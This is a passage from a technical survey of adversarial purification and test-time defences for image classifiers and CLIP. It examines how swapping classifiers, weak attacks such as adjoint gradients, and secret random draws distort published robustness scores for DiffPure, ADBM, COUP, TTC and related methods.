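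One experiment tested whether ADBM works only with the classifier it was trained with by moving it to two other classifiers without retraining. For comparison, a separate version was trained with each new classifier. The scores are for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255.

| Classifier at test time | DiffPure | ADBM trained with WideResNet-70-16 | ADBM trained with the test classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
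| WideResNet-28-10 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| Vision transformer | 25.0% | 28.9% | 30.9% |

On the smaller WideResNet, the transferred version does practically as well as the retrained one. On the transformer, it gains 3.9 points over DiffPure, compared with 5.9 for the retrained version, so about a third of the retrained version's advantage depends on training with the same classifier. These differences are small for tests on 512 images, where the main results vary by about two points between runs. Still, ADBM scores higher than DiffPure in every row, which is reasonable evidence that it is a better purifier for standard classifiers generally. Replacing the WideResNet with the transformer changes either purifier's score much more than switching purifiers does.

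The purifiers in *AMRM-Pure* also keep most of their advantage. MaskDiT fine-tuned with a WideResNet-28-10 scored 58.37% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 54.22% with a ResNet-50, about 16 points above DiffPure both times. In the earlier table, fine-tuned MaskDiT scored 63.94% with the WideResNet-70-16. If that version was fine-tuned with the same network, as seems likely, the mismatch lowers the score by 5 to 6 points.

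Comparing such purifiers with DiffPure raises a second question of fairness, even when every purifier is paired with the same classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained without attacks or the classifier, whereas AToP and ADBM train their purifiers using labelled images, adversarial perturbations and the classifier's gradients. This is much like adversarial training, except that it changes the weights of g instead of those of f. The static model is still a standard classifier with a score near zero, so the purifier's gain over it includes the whole effect of this training.

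For someone protecting an existing classifier, that credit may be proper, since they care about the final score and whether they are able to fine-tune a purifier. For comparing purification methods, the score with a classifier that wasn't used to train the purifier is more informative, because DiffPure isn't trained with any of the classifiers it protects. Even in that comparison, ADBM benefits from having been trained on attacks. Li and colleagues partly address this by testing with ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, which they didn't use in training. With the WideResNet-70-16, ADBM scored 5.3 and 2.5 points higher than DiffPure on these tests, so its advantage isn't limited to the ℓ∞ attacks used in its training.

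### From a standard classifier to an adversarially trained one

Swapping a standard classifier for an adversarially trained one is a more important test, because this difference distorts published comparisons most. Nie and colleagues tried it with DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, DiffPure with a standard WideResNet-70-16 had 71.29% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues had 68.56% without a purifier. Putting DiffPure in front of the adversarially trained classifier gave higher robust accuracy than either defence alone.

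Even so, DiffPure must have gained far less with the robust classifier than the 71 points it gained with the standard one. The robust classifier has 92.23% clean accuracy, so DiffPure could add at most 23.67 points unless it also corrects mistakes the classifier makes without an attack. Nie and colleagues report a similar improvement for ℓ2 perturbations, where the robust classifier alone scored 81.44% and DiffPure with a standard classifier scored 80.60%.

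The other experiment of this kind concerns COUP, a purifier that uses the classifier while it cleans the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, argue that a diffusion purifier can wash out the details a classifier needs. At every denoising step, COUP therefore also moves the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its leading label. In place of the gradient of log p(x), which makes the image more realistic, it follows the gradient of

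log p(x) + λ · log maxᵧ p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. The best value of λ in their experiments was 1.

On CIFAR-10, COUP raised the score of a standard WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack from zero to 73.05%. It raised the score of an adversarially trained classifier by only 6.25 points, from 70.90% to 77.15%, under APGD with only the cross-entropy loss.

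The smaller room for improvement explains only part of this. COUP gained about 76% of the available points on the standard classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 96.09%. On the robust classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, it gained 29% of the 21.54 points available. The attack on the robust classifier was only one component of AutoAttack, so using the same attack on both classifiers would probably widen the contrast.

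Zhang and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier's lower clean accuracy may make it worse at guiding purification. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional simulation in which a point drifts randomly during purification. Guidance from an accurate classifier makes the point less likely to end up in the wrong class, but guidance from a sufficiently noisy one is unreliable. Changing the classifier therefore also changes the purifier, as it does for HD and Anti-Adversary.

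PixelDefend, too, helped a standard classifier slightly but not an adversarially trained one. These experiments show that a purifier's gain with a standard classifier is a poor predictor of its gain with a robust one. They don't show whether the ranking of purifiers also changes. Testing that would require putting at least two purifiers in front of both kinds of classifier and attacking every combination equally hard. DiffPure and COUP have each been tested with both kinds, but the two tests used different robust classifiers and different attacks.

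### Why gains under a weak attack do not count

A more serious problem with the positive results for DiffPure and COUP with robust classifiers is that the attacks were too weak. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure scored 89.58%, roughly its clean accuracy, when Nie and colleagues computed AutoAttack images on the classifier alone, and 70.64% when AutoAttack targeted the whole system. A faster version of DiffPure scored 42.4% under the 200-step attack by Li and colleagues. The classifier alone has no robustness, so the measured gain from purification could be 90, 71 or 42 points depending on the attack.

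COUP's score also dropped. *AMRM-Pure* reports 41.72% for it with a standard WideResNet-28-10 under the 200-step attack, more than 31 points below the score that Zhang and colleagues reported. They measured their gain of 6.25 points on the robust classifier with only one component of AutoAttack, so it counts as evidence only if it holds under an attack as strong as the 200-step one. It could easily disappear, as similar gains did when Croce and colleagues re-evaluated other defences.

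The re-evaluations showed that when a purifier fails, the score drops by far more points with a standard classifier behind it than with a robust one. A weak attack therefore tends to exaggerate the gain more on the standard classifier, so the error tends not to cancel out in a swap, even though the same attack is used on both classifiers.

The architecture experiments are more reliable in this respect, since Li and colleagues found that neither more steps nor more random draws lowered DiffPure's score further. The best-tested conclusion from classifier swaps is therefore that the same purifier can score very differently with standard classifiers of different architectures. Whether a diffusion purifier improves a well-trained robust classifier is still uncertain.

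### Certified accuracy

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks by replacing the attack with a proof. The usual method for purifiers is randomised smoothing with a denoiser. Evaluators add Gaussian noise z of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image x, clean each copy with a denoiser d, and pass it to the classifier f. The system predicts the label that f(d(x + z)) gives most often.

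Let p be the probability of that label. The prediction then stays the same under every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This simple bound assumes that the second most common label takes all the remaining probability. Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate it from the samples and use a value that the true p very probably exceeds. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images for which the prediction is correct and R is at least r. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, it cannot overstate the true robust accuracy.

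Salman and colleagues introduced this use of a denoiser in 2020, training denoisers for the purpose. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead used an off-the-shelf diffusion model that cleans the image in one step. Both methods can place the denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so the choice of classifier also affects certified scores.

For example, suppose that σ = 0.25 and that two classifiers are tested behind the same denoiser. On one test image, the first labels 90% of the cleaned copies correctly and the second labels 99% correctly. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, the formula gives radii of about 0.32 and 0.58. Certification at a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.977, so the image is certified only with the second classifier. If this happened on many images, the second system would have a much higher certified accuracy, and readers of a table that listed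 only the denoisers would attribute the classifier's gain to the denoiser.

These radii can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ budgets used elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, three times the larger radius in the example.

The classifier's accuracy on denoised images matters here, rather than its accuracy under attack. A standard classifier can therefore do well, and developers can improve it by fine-tuning it on the denoiser's output. Robustness still helps if it makes the classifier more tolerant of the denoiser's errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, prove that

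Pr[ ‖x − d(x + z)‖ > r ] ≤ T / r,

where T is the average distance between an original image and its denoised version. If a classifier labels everything within r of the original correctly, it will be right on at least a share 1 − T/r of the denoised images. With T = 0.5, for instance, that share is at least 75% for a classifier that tolerates a distance of 2, and at least 90% for one that tolerates a distance of 5. The bound is crude, but it shows that the same denoiser can certify more with a classifier that is more tolerant.

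The choice of classifier can even decide which denoiser looks better. Li, Chen and colleagues describe a dataset with only two points, +1 and −1, which we can treat as two classes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a one-step diffusion denoiser maps a noisy value x to tanh(x), the average of the two points weighted by how likely each is given x. It turns 0.2 into about 0.197, which lies between the classes. Their purifier uses a consistency model, which also needs only one step but learns to return a realistic image. It would turn 0.2 into exactly +1.

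If the classifier changes its label at 0, each point has a certified radius of 1 with either denoiser, because both denoisers' outputs have the same sign as x. Suppose the classifier changes its label at 0.3 instead. It still labels both clean points correctly, and the results with the consistency model stay the same. With the one-step denoiser, the system's decision boundary moves to x = 0.31, so the certified radius shrinks to 0.69 for the point at +1 and grows to 1.31 for the point at −1. At a radius of 0.9, certified accuracy is now 100% with the consistency model and 50% with the one-step denoiser, although the two were tied with the first classifier.

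## Stronger attacks with the classifier held fixed

Comparing purifiers on the same classifier is fair only if the attacks work about equally well on each one. DiffPure's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from about 71% in 2022 to about 46%, and to about 17% in a test that gives the attacker more information. The first large drop occurred with the same classifier, so most of the fall came from better attacks.

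### DiffPure's scores since 2022

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% with a standard WideResNet-28-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 46.84% with the same classifier but a different attack. Li and colleagues later measured 45.83%. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite a result of 16.8% from another group's "deterministic white-box" test, which controls the purifier's random draws.

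| Robust accuracy | Source | Standard classifier | Attack | Steps | Random draws per step | Attacker knows the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.64% | Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 100 | 20 | No |
| 46.84% | Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 200 | 20 | No |
| 45.83% | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, full gradients | 200 | 20 | No |
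| 16.8% | Test cited by Liu and Wei | – | White-box, fixed draws | – | – | Yes |

In the first three tests, the attacker knew everything about the purifier and classifier except the random draws. Each test used 512 images and a budget of 8/255.

The second and third scores come from different classifiers, although they seem to agree. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% and Lee and Kim 51.13%. The attack by Li and colleagues therefore lowered the score on that network by 5.3 points, rather than by the one point that separates the second and third scores. Liu and Wei list all four scores without naming the classifiers, so the drop to 16.8% may also be partly due to a change of classifier.

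### Why the first attack was too weak

Computing the gradient naively through DiffPure's 100 small denoising steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards, reconstructing the intermediate images and computing the gradient along the way. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with steps of a practical size, the reconstructed images differ from those the purifier produced, which makes the gradient wrong.

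Nie and colleagues had checked the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. They had also found that making the steps ten times smaller barely changed robust accuracy, but neither check revealed how weak the attack was.

Lee and Kim instead computed an exact gradient for a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps. They then tested the resulting perturbations on the full 100-step version. The table compares the two kinds of gradient under two attacks, all with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The top-left score is the original, and the others are from Lee and Kim.

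| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Shortened purifier | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Under PGD, replacing only the adjoint gradients with gradients from the shortened purifier lowers the score by 27.5 points. PGD is the stronger attack with the shortened purifier's gradients but the weaker one with adjoint gradients, so comparing the attacks using only the adjoint method would have favoured the wrong one. Even a shortened purifier with four steps gave a score of 62.93%, lower than the adjoint method's.

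The adjoint method had also flattered SODEF. With direct gradients, AutoAttack reduced SODEF's accuracy to 49.28%, compared with 53.69% for its TRADES classifier alone.

Too few random draws can also weaken an attack. Nie and colleagues chose 20 draws after finding that more made no difference. However, averaging over more draws removes only random error, so if the gradient is also systematically wrong, the score can level off long before the attack has found the adversarial perturbations that exist.

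Li and colleagues discuss the earlier evaluations in an appendix, where they criticise the adjoint method and point out that Lee and Kim's shortened purifier doesn't give the full gradient either. Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023) computed the full gradient and measured 53.52%, but Li and colleagues argue that this evaluation used too few attack steps or random draws.

Their own attack computes the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%. Both results are within the variation between runs, so this kind of attack seems to be about as strong as it can get.

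An attack with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for one image. Lee and Kim estimate that even a 30-step purifier would take almost ten days to test on one A100 graphics card.

A shorter purifier can reduce the computation needed for testing without changing the result much. Using DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising, Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 denoising steps, 42.16% with five and 41.41% with one. A long purification process can therefore increase the computation an attack requires without making the system more robust to an attacker who has enough computing power.

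### Two attacks with the same name

Naming the attack and the number of draws doesn't fully specify a test. Yeh and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version for random defences on DiffPure in two ways, both with 20 draws and the same WideResNet-28-10. The original code passes the whole denoising process to an equation solver and makes one adjoint call for the gradient. Their version calls the solver separately for each of the 100 steps, which gives the attack access to the intermediate images.

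DiffPure scored 76.56% with the original code and 64.06% with Yeh and colleagues' code. The test used only 64 CIFAR-10 images, so the gap is eight images. The original code also gave higher scores on CIFAR-100 (26.56% against 20.31%) and on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 (46.88% against 28.13%). The 64.06% is close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim measured under AutoAttack with their own gradients. Yeh and colleagues therefore probably corrected a real fault, although PGD lowers the score much further.

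An attack can also be better suited to attacking one purifier than another. Yeh and colleagues tested DiffPure and their own two-path purifier with DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. DiffPure scored 46.88% and their purifier scored 93.75%, but they explain that DiffAttack targets only one of the two paths. Under PGD, DiffPure again scored 46.88%, while their purifier scored 53.12%.

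They also count longer attack times as an advantage of the defence. The PGD attack took about 6.3 hours per image on their purifier and one hour on DiffPure. The longer time may deter some attackers, but it also makes an incomplete test more likely.

### Rankings that change with the attack

Lee and Kim found that a stronger attack lowers some purifiers' scores more than others, so old rankings no longer hold. The table compares purifiers in front of a standard WideResNet-28-10. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that pulls the image towards the input while denoising, to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it without this guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity to the input.

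| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, no guidance | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| GDMP, squared-error guidance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| GDMP, SSIM guidance | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |
| ADP | 85.66% | 66.91% | 33.48% |

Under PGD, SSIM guidance removes most of GDMP's robustness. Under BPDA, however, the three versions of GDMP are practically tied, and SSIM guidance looks like the best choice because of its clean accuracy. GDMP with squared-error guidance is 8.7 points ahead of ADP under BPDA but 9.4 points behind it under PGD. ADP's robustness also falls, and the re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues had already reported such a fall.

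BPDA relies on the purifier returning roughly the image it received, but Liu and Wei found this to be a poor assumption for diffusion purifiers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between the attacked images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any pixel value from 0.031 to 0.316.

### Diffusion purification in front of a robust classifier

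Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, but their attack used adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim tested the combination with their stronger attack and found that purification made the classifier worse. Their diffusion purifier used five denoising steps, and they varied the number of forward steps, which sets how much noise is added before denoising.

| Classifier | No purifier | 100 forward steps | 200 forward steps |
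|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier lowered the stronger classifier's score by 10.8 points at the lower noise level and by 16.1 points at the higher one (200 forward steps). In a separate experiment, possibly with a different number of denoising steps, a standard classifier with the purifier scored 44.77% and 50.43% at the same two levels. At the higher level, three classifiers whose robust accuracies without the purifier were roughly 0%, 55% and 69% all scored between 50% and 53% with it.

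One reason may be that the purifier, like HD, moves images outside the range in which the classifier is robust. Liu and Wei measured changes of about ten times the budget.

Five denoising steps can also reduce clean accuracy considerably, so some of the loss may come from poor denoising rather than the attack. After this experiment, the gain reported by Nie and colleagues is no longer good evidence that combining the two defences gives more robustness than either gives alone, but the experiment doesn't prove that every diffusion purifier harms every robust classifier.

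### Whether the attacker may know the random draws

In the test that produced the drop to 16.8%, the attacker knows which random draws the purifier will make. Researchers disagree about whether this is fair.

In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat unpredictability as a legitimate part of a defence. Their purifier, DiffAP, uses new noise at every denoising step. As they increased the share of new noise from none to all, robust accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients rose steadily. The practical argument for treating unpredictability this way is that a deployed system can draw its noise after receiving the image, so the attacker cannot know the noise in advance.

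Liu and Wei argue that evaluators should fix the random draws to measure how much the purifier itself protects the classifier. In their view, the rest of the measured robustness is gradient masking, which averaging over draws doesn't remove. They found that the draws affected the purified image about 170 times as strongly as small changes to the input did. With the draws fixed, the purifier shrank the typical distance between neighbouring inputs and their centre from 1.004 to 0.241. They attribute the genuine gain in robustness to this compression.

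The two tests measure different things, even with perfect attacks. Let h(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system labels an image correctly with perturbation δ and random draws ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

E[ min h(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min E[ h(δ, ξ) ],

where E averages over ξ and each minimum is over all δ within the budget. On the left, the attacker sees the draws and then chooses a perturbation. On the right, one perturbation has to work across all draws.

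Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely draws and a different perturbation defeats each one. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who has to guess succeeds 10% of the time. This gap comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the draw, not from a failed search, so Liu and Wei go too far if they attribute all of it to masking. But the protection weakens if the attacker can retry. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%.

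Other results suggest that early attacks exaggerated the benefit of randomness. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% for DiffPure but only 39.86% for a version that adds no noise while denoising, a gap of 31 points. With better gradients, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% and 35.96%, a gap of 11 points. Li and colleagues found a gap of less than 5 points between similar samplers, though with a different classifier. At a higher noise level, Lee and Kim found that the less random sampler did no worse.

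Lee and Kim also combined the predictions from up to 40 purification runs. This leaves much less randomness for the attacker to deal with, but robust accuracy stayed about the same. Luck in individual runs therefore probably explains little of DiffPure's score in the mid-forties, unless the attack also missed the weaknesses of the combined system.

A reader comparing two purifiers needs to know whether each test kept the purifier's random draws secret from the attacker. A score with secret draws measures how well a system resists an attacker who gets one try, and it shouldn't be ranked against another purifier's score with known draws.

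### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, uses smooth, low-frequency perturbations. *TARO*, from May 2026, says it causes standard diffusion purification to collapse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, notes that DiffBreak limits LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, and not the ℓ∞ norm, so individual pixel values may change by more than 8/255. A low score under DiffBreak is evidence of weakness to a different kind of perturbation and can't be added to the series from 70.64% to 45.83%.

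*TARO* also describes a fault that affects purifiers which optimise the image by gradient steps. One such step is

x′ = x − η∇ℓ(x),

where ℓ is the purifier's own loss. An attacker needs the derivative of x′ with respect to x, which is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of ℓ. If the software treats ∇ℓ(x) as a constant, H disappears and only the identity is left. The attack then amounts to BPDA, even if the paper says that it differentiates through the whole purifier. *TARO* reports that mistakes of this kind can severely inflate robustness scores.

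*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests an attacker who has no access to the target purifier. Its attack, PGDTransfer, computes perturbations through a DDIM purifier and applies them unchanged to other purifiers. With a shared classifier and a budget of 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers. The CIFAR-10 tests use a larger budget of 8/255, so the results are not directly comparable. The attacker also knows the exact classifier. The paper finds that transfer is weak when the perturbations come from a much simpler purifier.

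PGDTransfer is much more demanding than a transfer attack computed on the classifier alone, because its perturbations have already survived one purifier.

### Purified standard classifiers against adversarial training

Someone who can choose any complete system will want to know whether a purifier with a standard classifier is more robust than an adversarially trained classifier. RobustBench can't be used to compare them directly because its rules exclude most purifiers. The table combines RobustBench's most robust CIFAR-10 model, as recorded by Bunzel in 2026, with results from Li and colleagues and from Lee and Kim. Every purifier is in front of a standard WideResNet-70-16, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

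| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Diffusion-network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust RobustBench model | 93.6% | 75.28% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.72% | 0 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.53% | 56.88% | 4,700 |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 5 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 90.49% | 45.83% | 100 |
| DiffPure, 5 steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 5 |

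The adversarially trained models were tested with AutoAttack and the purifiers with 200-step PGD with 20 draws, the stronger of the two attacks on diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim's purifier adds and removes noise eight times, for a total of 470 denoising steps, and combines ten such runs. The last column doesn't translate directly into time, because the networks differ in size and each system also runs its classifier. Still, the adversarially trained models need only one pass through a classifier.

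At this budget, adversarial training gives the more robust system, with better clean accuracy and usually far less computation per prediction. The best purifier in the *AMRM-Pure* experiments scored 63.94% on the same standard network, more than 11 points below the RobustBench leader. However, adversarial training can require a lot of data. Wang and colleagues trained on about 50 million images generated by diffusion models.

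DiffPure still gains more than 40 points over its static model, so the comparison doesn't show that the purifiers are ineffective. That gain matters to someone who can't retrain an existing classifier. The comparison also doesn't show how a purifier would affect the RobustBench leader, and Lee and Kim's results suggest that it could make that model less robust.

The ranking of the systems also depends on the type of perturbation. Li and colleagues tested the same models with ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, which neither Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier nor ADBM had been trained on. The classifier's score fell to 28.98%, while DiffPure scored 60.8% and ADBM 63.3%. Under ℓ1 perturbations, the scores were 8.48%, 44.3% and 49.6% respectively. A purifier may therefore be the better choice when the type of attack is unknown.

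Li and colleagues also argue for purifiers as a defence against attackers without access to gradients. On SVHN, they used three query-based attacks and one transfer attack. ADBM averaged 93.21% accuracy across the four, compared with about 78% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Their table gives 81.38% for that classifier, but this average includes its clean accuracy. They computed the transferred perturbations on a classifier without a purifier. ADBM's advantage may therefore be much smaller against an attacker who expects purification and prepares the images on a similar purifier, as in PGDTransfer.

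## The same problem in test-time defences for CLIP

Test-time defences are attractive for CLIP because retraining it to resist attacks tends to damage its ability to label photographs from classes it wasn't trained on. However, most published scores for these defences were measured on the original CLIP, which has almost no robustness of its own, and against attackers who don't know about the defence. The gains have been much smaller when researchers added the same defences to versions of CLIP that already resist attacks.

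### CLIP and its fine-tuned versions

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

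Adversarial fine-tuning is a short run of adversarial training that starts from the pretrained CLIP and changes only the image network. TeCoA trains this network to match attacked images with the correct text. PMG-AFT does the same but adds two loss terms that keep the network close to the original CLIP. FARE uses no labels and trains the network to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean image.

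In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned all three versions on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, using two-step PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255, and tested them on 16 other datasets. The original CLIP averaged 61.51% clean accuracy and 2.70% robust accuracy at the same budget. TeCoA raised robust accuracy to 26.54% but lowered clean accuracy to 40.25%.

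These versions are robust only compared with the original. At 4/255, TeCoA kept 6.51%, and the best version fine-tuned at that larger budget kept only 10.70%.

### How the test-time counterattack works

Test-time counterattack (TTC), the defence that Xing and colleagues propose, first checks whether an image is suspiciously stable. Let v(x) be the embedding of image x and n some random noise. TTC calculates

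τ = ‖v(x + n) − v(x)‖ / ‖v(x)‖,

which is the relative distance that the noise moves the embedding. Xing and colleagues found that small amounts of noise move attacked images less than clean ones. They argue that an attack pushes an image along the directions to which the network responds most strongly, so random noise, which mostly points elsewhere, has little further effect.

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise it looks for the perturbation δ that moves the embedding furthest from where it is now:

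maximise ‖v(x + δ) − v(x)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

TTC takes two gradient steps by default, then averages the perturbations from all steps, with more weight on the later ones. It relies on the current embedding being wrong, so that moving away from that embedding is likely to help, because it has no information about the right label or the direction in which it lies.

### One defence on four versions of CLIP

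Xing and colleagues also ran TTC on the three fine-tuned versions, which makes their study a classifier-swap experiment. The table gives averages over the 16 datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The attacker knew the model's weights but did not know that TTC would alter the image.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy with TTC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
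| Original CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | 39.17% | 36.47 |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% | 33.85% | 13.85 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% | 30.81% | 2.05 |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 29.06% | 2.52 |

TTC therefore adds about 36, 14, 2 or 3 points, depending on the model. Limited headroom explains only part of the difference, because TTC also recovers different shares of the gap between clean and robust accuracy: 62% on the original CLIP, 45% on FARE, 18% on TeCoA and 15% on PMG-AFT.

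The averages hide some exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the original CLIP with TTC scored 28.75%, while PMG-AFT scored 40.66% with no test-time defence at all.

Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a loss of sensitivity. When they added noise to clean images, the embeddings of the fine-tuned models moved orders of magnitude less than those of the original. TTC works by moving the embedding, so it has less effect on a model whose embeddings hardly move. FARE kept more of its sensitivity than the other two and gained more from TTC.

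Alternatively, the attack may have been too weak to test the defence. Ten steps of PGD on the original CLIP produce a perturbation that defeats CLIP without TTC, but it may stop working once TTC changes the image. If so, the 36 points mostly measure how easily TTC disrupts an attack that wasn't designed for it.

A result in the same study supports this. With TTC in place, the four models rank in the order of their clean accuracy, as they would under a weak attack.

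The second is the score of a much simpler defence called TTE, which averages CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped copies of the image. It reached 33.28% on average, and on CIFAR-10 it beat TTC by more than 12 points. An attacker who knew about the copies could attack all nine at once by averaging their gradients, so TTE probably scored this well largely because the attacker didn't know about them. TTE's results also varied much more between runs than TTC's. Random noise alone reached only 3.86%, so not every change to the image is an effective defence.

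The two explanations are compatible, and the swap can't separate them. A model that responds little to small pixel changes is more robust on its own and also responds less to the changes TTC makes, so both explanations predict small gains on TeCoA and PMG-AFT. An attack that included TTC, run on all four models, would help to separate them. If the gain on the original CLIP remained large under that attack, that would favour the sensitivity explanation.

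A third factor may be how TTC calculates τ. On the fine-tuned models, it still uses the original CLIP, because the fine-tuned networks barely react to noise. But the attacker computed the perturbations on the fine-tuned model, so the attacked images may not be unusually stable under the original one. TTC could then add only random noise to some of them.

### Older defences on a model they were not built for

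Xing and colleagues compared TTC with two older defences, Hedge Defense (HD) and Anti-Adversary. On the original CLIP at 1/255, HD scored 13.81% and Anti-Adversary 12.01%, both at least about 25 points below TTC.

This comparison is unfair in the opposite direction from comparisons that credit a purifier with its classifier's robustness. HD's developers presented it as an addition to adversarially trained models, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes another CLIP defence, also says that HD assumes labelled training or an adversarially trained network. The original CLIP was not adversarially trained and has no fixed set of classes. Anti-Adversary's best-known results also came from adversarially trained classifiers.

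It would be fairer to test HD and Anti-Adversary on TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE too, but Xing and colleagues tested only TTC on these models. HD added 2 to 4 points to adversarially trained image classifiers when the attacker ignored it, and TTC added 2 to 3 points to TeCoA and PMG-AFT under the same kind of attack. TTC's lead over HD could therefore disappear on those models.

Adapting a defence to CLIP can also change what it does. On image classifiers, Anti-Adversary almost never changes the predicted label, so its true gain is zero. The CLIP version raises the image's similarity to the best-matching text and lowers average clean accuracy from 61.51% to 57.35%, so it must change some labels. The zero-gain argument therefore doesn't apply to this version, and its results provide little evidence about the original method.

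Later papers kept the two defences as baselines but report widely different scores for them. The table shows average robust accuracy on the original CLIP under ten-step PGD at 1/255. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are versions of CLIP's image network that cut the image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide.

| Source | CLIP version | Datasets | HD | Anti-Adversary | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 13.81% | 12.01% | 39.17% |
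| Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise* | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 20.42% | 24.09% | 39.17% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe* | ViT-B/16 | 16 | 11.0% | 34.4% | 24.5% |

The first two rows use the same network, datasets, budget and stated settings for both older defences, but Anti-Adversary scores twice as high in the second row. Deng and colleagues also report AutoAttack results for HD, in which its clean and robust accuracies are identical to undefended CLIP's on all 16 datasets. HD's average clean accuracy is 61.29% in these results but 48.99% in their PGD results. The two figures should agree, so the AutoAttack results for HD probably come from CLIP with the defence switched off.

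In the third row, Anti-Adversary is ahead of TTC by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues also tested both defences on ViT-B/32 and on the larger ViT-L/14, with the same attack:

| Type of dataset | Anti-Adversary, ViT-B/32 | TTC, ViT-B/32 | Anti-Adversary, ViT-L/14 | TTC, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 39.1% | 43.5% | 67.9% | 33.3% |
| Fine-grained classes | 12.6% | 27.5% | 48.0% | 39.7% |
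| Scenes | 7.0% | 17.5% | 22.0% | 19.7% |
| Specialised images | 19.9% | 22.4% | 30.9% | 15.5% |

TTC does better than the other defence on all four types with the smaller network and worse on all four with the larger one. Both networks are original CLIPs with robust accuracies between 0.2% and 6.6%, so the reversal doesn't come from adversarial training. The attack didn't account for either defence, so the table doesn't show which is more robust, but it does show that a ranking can depend entirely on the choice of CLIP.

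### Which versions of CLIP later papers used

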